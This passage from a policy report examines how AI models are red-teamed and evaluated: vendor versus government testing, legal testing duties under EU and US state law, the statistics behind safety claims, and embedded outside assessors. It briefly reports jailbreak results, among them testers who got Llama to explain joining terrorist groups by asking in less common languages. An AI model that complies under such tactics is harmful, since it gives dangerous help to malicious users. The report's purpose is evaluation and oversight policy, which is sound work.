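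The government is indeed short of capacity. The Associated Press reported that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). The center's director lost his job within days of starting in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Other agencies have similar trouble. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies responsible for a new classified testing process, has lost a third of its staff.

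The proposal would also let the government choose what to test, which the developer usually does in commercial red teaming. Evaluators could test a Chinese model with public weights without asking its developer for anything.

A shortage of government experts makes a contractor harder to supervise. If an evaluator reports that a model scored 67% on a secret chemistry test, an official who wants to interpret that number needs to know how hard the questions were, how the graders treated partial answers and refusals, and whether the version tested had its safeguards on. An agency with nobody who can check these things will end up accepting the evaluator's interpretation along with its data. To avoid this, the government would need to keep enough specialists to write some questions itself and rescore a sample of the answers.

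The vendor's role has also grown in Scale AI's own descriptions. In February 2025 the company said the agreement would enable the government "to create benchmarks, while independent entities conduct the technical testing". By May 2026 it said that it builds the benchmarks and conducts the testing, while the government supplies subject expertise and interprets the results. The later description seems a fair account of how DualChem came about, but this arrangement leaves the government with less control over what a score means.

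Scale AI would profit from the plan, and it isn't independent of the companies it would assess, because it sells them data and Meta owns nearly half of it. Its diagnosis may still be right, but these conflicts of interest are a good reason for the government to use several evaluators and to bar each from judging models it helped train.

Others would rather the government build more of its own capacity. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an opinion piece, compares CAISI unfavorably with Britain's AI Security Institute and complains that the American system for vetting models has little influence on what happens to them. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The government can already do some of this work. In its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique and found that DeepSeek's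 most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models in the comparison. But CAISI did not complete the evaluation within days of the models' release, which is the speed Scale AI wants.

In May 2026 the government also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Two months later, NIST announced a testing program with its own exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026), so vendors aren't the only possible source of secret test questions.

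### Crowds without a labeling company

Governments have also run crowd red-teaming exercises without relying on a labeling company to supply the attackers. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public red-teaming events, conducted two such exercises for American agencies in 2024.

In the Defense Department's exercise, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the department's own medical services tested three popular language models on two possible uses in military medicine, summarizing doctors' notes and answering medical questions. In January 2025 the department announced that the testers had recorded more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. It said it would use the results to develop benchmark datasets for judging future vendors' products.

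These testers had an advantage over most paid crowds because they knew the subject and resembled the people who would use the product. But the announcement didn't name the models or give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 800 findings. The findings were also only potential weaknesses, and several may have described the same one.

NIST's exercise took place at a security conference in Virginia in October 2024. Over two days, a few dozen AI researchers attacked four systems, including Meta's Llama and a tool for generating video avatars, and used NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI to classify what they found. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the teams had discovered 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. Some had asked Llama in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu how to join terrorist groups, and it had explained how.

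The participants also criticized the guidance itself, parts of which they thought were too loosely defined to apply. That may have been the most useful result for NIST, and a vendor working through a fixed list of harms would have had little reason to report it. NIST never published its report on the exercise. Unnamed sources told WIRED that the report was one of several AI documents NIST withheld for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

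Neither exercise compared its testers with a vendor's, so it's unclear which would have found more problems. The exercises show that an agency can recruit capable attackers without a labeling company, at least when it employs the relevant specialists or can find them at a conference, though recruiting them for every new model would be harder.

### Limits on what the center publishes

By the summer of 2026, the Wall Street Journal had reported a wider restriction on the center's publications, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources said that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed on June 2.

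Official documents confirm part of this. On June 30, the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) released a letter asking two White House officials, including Michael Kratsios, formerly of Scale AI, to let the center publish its research. Budd, a Republican, referred to "reports" that officials had directed the center to stop, so his letter is evidence that he took the story seriously, but not independent proof of an order.

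In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, made a narrower complaint in a letter to the commerce secretary, asking why CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's press release about the letter, *Khanna Raises Alarm* (2026), also cites news reporting and describes the missing material as an omission from CAISI's latest work. CAISI may therefore have published some evaluations without this material, rather than halting publication completely.

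The Associated Press reported on November 8, without attributing the claim to a source, that the center had stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions. The public evidence that publication stopped is therefore stronger than the evidence about who ordered it, which still depends on the Journal's unnamed sources.

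According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a description of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website in May without explanation. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration hadn't released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worried that officials might soften or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Outside evaluators could reduce that risk if they were free to publish, but Scale AI's plan doesn't guarantee that freedom. Under the plan, evaluators would deliver their findings to the government, which would issue warnings to agencies, infrastructure operators and industry. The plan doesn't mention warning the public.

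DualChem came out during this period, and Scale AI gave the public account of it. Fenkell told FedScoop that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. If CAISSI doesn't publish that analysis, outsiders will know how the models scored but not how dangerous the government thinks they are.

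## When vendor results can support a deployment or compliance claim

A developer can cite a vendor's red-team results to support claims ranging from "the model was tested" to "the model is safe." AI laws require some developers to test their models and publish certain information, but they mostly don't specify who must do the testing. Advertising law applies to what a developer tells its customers. Neither kind of law determines how much evidence a given claim needs.

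### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rule | Would a paid vendor's test count? | What the developer must document | Are testers' qualifications or independence defined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, as adversarial testing | The adversarial testing | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | As an outside evaluation, only if the vendor is independent and qualified | Methods, results, testers' access and the choice of evaluator | Yes, both |
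| California's SB 53 | Probably, if it assessed catastrophic risk | Summaries of assessments and results, and how far third parties were involved | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Left to any future state rules |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No, the government runs its own tests | Nothing | No |

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks (large-scale harms specific to such models). The article doesn't specify who must do the testing, so a developer can use its own staff, invited experts or a vendor's crowd workers. A campaign that only tests for offensive jokes probably wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't address systemic risks.

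Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, and those that don't must show the European Commission that they comply in some other way. The code's section on these models, the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is much stricter about testers than the law is. Developers that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own. These outside evaluators must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must reach their conclusions free from its control.

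Payment alone doesn't disqualify a vendor, since a company can accept a fee without depending on it. The definition gives no percentage, but a vendor that earned a third of its revenue from one developer would have trouble meeting it. Developer control is a more basic problem in the usual commercial job. If the developer decides which replies count as violations, the vendor isn't free to reach its own conclusions. A vendor could fix this by writing its own scoring rules and keeping the final say over the results.

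An outside evaluator also needs significant expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models and good information security. For testing teams, the code suggests qualifications such as a PhD or equivalent experience, three years of relevant work, or having designed a widely used evaluation method. Because these qualifications apply to the team, a vendor could plausibly meet them by having qualified specialists supervise crowdworkers, but a general crowd working only from a brief would not meet them.

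The developer must give evaluators enough time and suitable access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. SecureBio had 15 between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. That may have been enough because SecureBio had tested earlier models, but a vendor new to the work would struggle to finish in that time.

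A statement that a model complies with the code doesn't prove that an outsider tested it, because a developer can comply without outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when the new model is no riskier than an earlier model that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

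The code also gives examples of what makes a test rigorous, including large enough samples, keeping test data out of training, and either hiding information that could bias reviewers or reporting how well they agree. A vendor could do all of this. The developer must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally without redactions, and keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations for at least ten years. The public may see only a summary, so a regulator could check a vendor's work much more closely than a reader of the system card could.

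The code names four systemic risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Much of what crowd workers test for, such as hate speech and sexual content, falls outside these four. However, developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public mental health.

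California's SB 53 has a narrower subject, "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarize their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card.

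The law doesn't define "third-party evaluator", so a paid data vendor would seem to qualify if it helped assess a catastrophic risk, though one that tested only for bullying would not. The developer has to explain in its framework how it uses third parties, so it largely sets its own standard, but it has to keep any promise of independent testing it makes there.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A developer could break this rule by stating in a system card that a vendor had tested a model for biological weapons risks when it hadn't. An exaggerated statement about hate speech wouldn't break the rule, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include hate speech.

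An earlier draft of California's bill would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's bill also began with an audit requirement, but neither state kept it, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, California may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly blatant cases. This concern is reasonable, since an official reading a one-paragraph summary of a vendor's test would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

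New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. One difference that could matter for vendors is that a new state office can adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That office might be able to clarify who counts as a third-party evaluator without new legislation.

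In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gives vendors no role. It instructs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a mandatory license. A developer that takes part can truthfully say so, but the benchmark measures how capable a model is at cyberattacks, not how well its safeguards resist misuse.

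### What developers tell their customers

American advertising law covers many statements that the AI laws don't. Under a 1984 Federal Trade Commission policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would cause, the cost of getting better evidence and what experts in the field consider adequate. If an advertisement claims a particular level of support, with a phrase such as "tests prove", the company must have at least that level.

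A developer can't justify a claim it made at launch with red teaming that a vendor did afterward. The testing must also cover the subject of the claim. A developer that advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers needs evidence about teenagers and the problems they bring to chatbots. Even thousands of failed attempts to get bomb instructions would not support that claim. Vague praise such as "thoughtfully designed" is usually too subjective to need proof, but "independently tested" is a factual claim that someone can check.

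In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

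These allegations don't show that any vendor tested ChatGPT badly, but they involve a kind of harm that red-team campaigns can easily miss. A user who becomes more delusional over several weeks may never send a message that a tester would recognize as an attack. If a developer cited red teaming to defend a safety claim, the other side could reasonably ask whether anyone had tested conversations like that.

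### Four claims and the evidence they need

| Claim, from least to most demanding | Evidence it needs | Can a vendor's results support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing took place | Dates, model version, brief, number of testers, hours and attempts | Yes |
| Testers found certain faults and the developer fixed them | A confirmed list of faults, repeated retests of the released version, and new variations of each attack | Yes, ideally with a different company doing the retest |
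| The violation rate under stated conditions is below a given figure | Defined conditions, unused prompts, enough different testers, known scoring errors and a margin of error | Yes, if the client planned for it |
| The model is safe to release, or complies with the law | Analysis of likely users and attackers, tests of the whole product, and a standard for acceptable risk or a reading of the law | Only in part |

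Even the claim that testing took place can be wrong, because a vendor's total may include spam or tests of a version with different safeguards. The developer should check a sample of the transcripts and its own logs before repeating the vendor's numbers.

A developer needs to see an attack fail more than once before claiming to have fixed the fault. Suppose the attack worked 20% of the time on the old version. Even if the developer changed nothing, ten retries would all fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Bringing that chance below 5% would take 14 failed retries. Testers should also try new forms of the attack, and run every test on the version that the public will use, because a later update could bring the fault back.

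A claim about the violation rate needs a different kind of campaign. By the rule of three, a claim that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent conversations without a violation. If each worker holds 60 conversations and the correlation between them is 0.2, the developer would need 38,400 conversations from 640 workers. If each worker holds only ten, the developer would need 8,400 conversations from 840 workers, which is 30,000 fewer conversations with 200 more workers.

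That saving has a drawback, because ten conversations give a worker little time to become good at attacking the model. A developer could run one campaign with many people to estimate a rate and another with a few skilled people to search for serious faults. A single percentage combining both campaigns' results would be hard to interpret.

An attack success rate alone is not enough to show that a model is safe to release. A vendor can measure the rate, but the developer or a regulator has to decide how much risk is acceptable and defend that decision. The answer depends on what the model can do, who will use it and what other protections exist. A 1% violation rate might be tolerable for mild insults but not for working instructions for a biological weapon.

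Compliance claims vary in how much they cover. "We conducted and documented adversarial testing, as Article 55 requires" is only slightly harder to support than a claim that testing took place, provided the testing addressed systemic risks. "We comply with the safety chapter of the EU code" also covers outside evaluation, security, incident reporting and much else. A developer can truthfully claim to have met a narrow legal duty while saying little about whether its model is safe.

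### An invented system card sentence

Consider this sentence, which is invented:

> "Before release, 320 external red teamers held 40,000 conversations with the model, and fewer than 0.1% produced harmful content, confirming that the model is safe for general use."

The vendor's records could establish the first part. If they also show 32 violations, or 0.08%, the sentence is right about the conversations that took place, but it leaves out what the faults were and whether the developer fixed them. If the developer fixed them, the 0.08% describes the model before the repairs. Otherwise, the released model has 32 known examples of harmful behavior, and readers need to know how serious they are.

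Many readers would also take the sentence to mean that the model's violation rate is below 0.1%. Even if all 40,000 conversations were independent, 32 violations would give an upper confidence limit of about 0.11%. With 125 conversations per worker and a modest correlation of 0.05 among them, the limit would be roughly 0.18%. Both figures assume perfect scoring and apply only to people who behave like the vendor's workers. The difference from 0.1% is small in practice, but the test isn't precise enough to support the claim.

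The word "confirming" is the real problem. The campaign didn't examine ordinary use, establish what a skilled attacker could do or set a level of acceptable risk. A more careful developer could write this instead (also invented):

> "In September, 320 paid testers held 40,000 English conversations with a pre-release version. Reviewers judged 32 replies harmful. We changed the model, and a second company could not reproduce these faults in the released version."

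That sentence supports the first two claims and gives readers some of the information they need to assess the third. It might satisfy part of SB 53's requirement to disclose the role of third parties, but only if the testers were assessing catastrophic risks. It would not show that the vendor qualified as an independent evaluator under the EU code.

### What outside testing is for

OpenAI treats outside assessments as additional evidence for its own decisions. It describes three kinds: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and expert probing, in which specialists try realistic tasks and give structured feedback. It lists red teaming separately, as a way to stress-test safeguards and produce data for developing evaluations. Under this classification, a vendor's red-team campaign wouldn't ordinarily count as a third-party assessment.

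Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI gave biology experts a version of the model that would answer any request. The experts worked through their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. This produced evidence about what harm the model could do if its safeguards failed. A decision to release the model also needs evidence about whether people can get past those safeguards, which a crowd of red teamers can provide.

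The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. Some confirm the developer's work by repeating tests or checking its reasoning. Others test the developer's claims with different methods, including adversarial attacks. A third kind adds expertise or capacity to the developer's staff, with less emphasis on judging whether the developer's safety claims are true.

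Most vendor campaigns seem closest to supplementation, since the developer chooses the subject and the rules. A vendor that designed its own attacks could do the second kind of assessment. The Frontier Model Forum warns that adversarial testing results depend heavily on testers' skill and that the most dangerous attacks may emerge only after release. It also lists treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the reasoning errors that reviewers should look for, and this is the error in the invented sentence. Its guidance doesn't cover assessments of regulatory compliance, so a developer shouldn't cite it to support a compliance claim.

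*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute before it changed its name in February 2025, concludes that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a model as safe. Methods have improved since then, but unknown attackers and untested harms remain a problem.

The institute also found that expert red teaming usually covers a narrow set of subjects and tests each scenario only once, so even a government's red teaming may not support a claim about violation rates. The institute's practice of "preregistration" is more useful for such claims. Its staff write down their methods, scoring rules and the form of the final report before they receive the model. A data vendor could do the same at almost no cost, which would stop the vendor or its client from changing the definition of a violation after seeing the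 results.

Outside evaluators also want to keep their tests private from the developer. The institute asks for guarantees that developers won't log its tests, and developers that sign the EU code promise not to store or analyze evaluators' prompts and the model's replies without permission. In commercial red teaming, the client usually gets the transcripts because it is paying for them. A vendor that wants to produce both training data and evidence could hand over one set of conversations and keep another private until the developer has finished changing the model.

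### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two developers gave outside assessors much deeper access than a red-team vendor normally gets. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

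| | METR at Anthropic | Four organizations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each organization |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Payment | METR is a nonprofit that raises donations and has in the past declined developers' payment for evaluations | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment, which never depends on the findings |

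EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six employees with equipment and workspace. It also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions.

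The publication terms are a change for OpenAI. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided a version without safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

METR's first results from this kind of access at Anthropic appear in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An assessor that wanted only to please the company would probably have left out the second finding.

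Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the redacted evidence exists and that METR relied on it, though they can't check it.

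Data vendors could ask for the same right. A contract could let the vendor disclose that the developer had removed material from a published summary, and whether that material affected the conclusion, without revealing dangerous prompts or trade secrets. If the developer refused, the vendor could still sell its red teaming, but the developer would have less reason to call the results independent.

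METR's work at Anthropic assessed how much AI was accelerating research, not how well Claude resists attack, so it doesn't replace red teaming. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, though its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish. Accenture is a consulting company that also employs data workers, so a company like it can be both a labeling vendor and an assessor. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own its stock or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether a large contractor meets that standard depends on all the business it does with the developer, including work unrelated to testing.

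### Accredited auditors and what they would cost

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that they shouldn't. It compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers can't simply certify their own products as safe. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job.

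Assigning auditors neutrally would remove a vendor's main reason to please a developer, because the developer could no longer reward it with the next audit. A data vendor could in principle earn accreditation, then audit only developers that don't buy its other services. American and British government institutes also test models, so the federation overstates its case when it writes that safety claims rely "entirely" on developers' own tests or on vendors they select. But those institutes test only some models, and the American center has stopped publishing much of its work.

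The British institute's doubts about certification don't rule out accrediting auditors. Accreditation would establish that an auditor is competent and follows sound methods, which is easier than proving that a particular model is safe. An accrediting body could test a vendor's reviewers on transcripts with known answers and withdraw its approval if they missed too many violations. It would still have to agree on those answers, and experts often disagree about borderline replies.

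Developers would have to pay fees, and somebody would have to run the clearinghouse and supervise the auditors. Because the fees are optional, a developer that expected a bad result could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law pushed it to join. Mandatory fees would solve that problem but would need more political support than the audit requirements in California and New York received.

The time an audit takes could be a bigger obstacle. The British institute estimated that its most thorough tests, which include full expert red teaming, can take several weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a four-week audit would have taken more than a third of that interval. Auditors could start earlier on a similar version of the model, but they would have to show that the final version behaved the same way.

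Assigning auditors neutrally would also lose some experience. The testers who know a developer's safeguards best are often those who have worked with it before, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments. With only three or four qualified auditors for biological risks, the clearinghouse would have few to choose from. It could require a developer to change auditors every few years, so that each auditor had time to learn the developer's systems but not to become dependent on the developer.

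The clearinghouse would need protection from the government as well as from industry. The federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, which is partly why it proposes that the government oversee private auditors. But an administration that can stop a testing center from publishing could also pressure the body that assigns and accredits auditors. Giving auditors a legal right to publish their conclusions would reduce that danger.

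A second proposal, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is to bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The paper objects that under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency both helps set the standard for risky models and decides which models meet it. The research centers don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. The federation concedes that adding an assessor takes time and resources but considers this manageable because the centers already work under Defense Department contracts. They would be well suited to checking classified cyber tests, but because they depend on the government, they would be less convincing as judges of its decisions.
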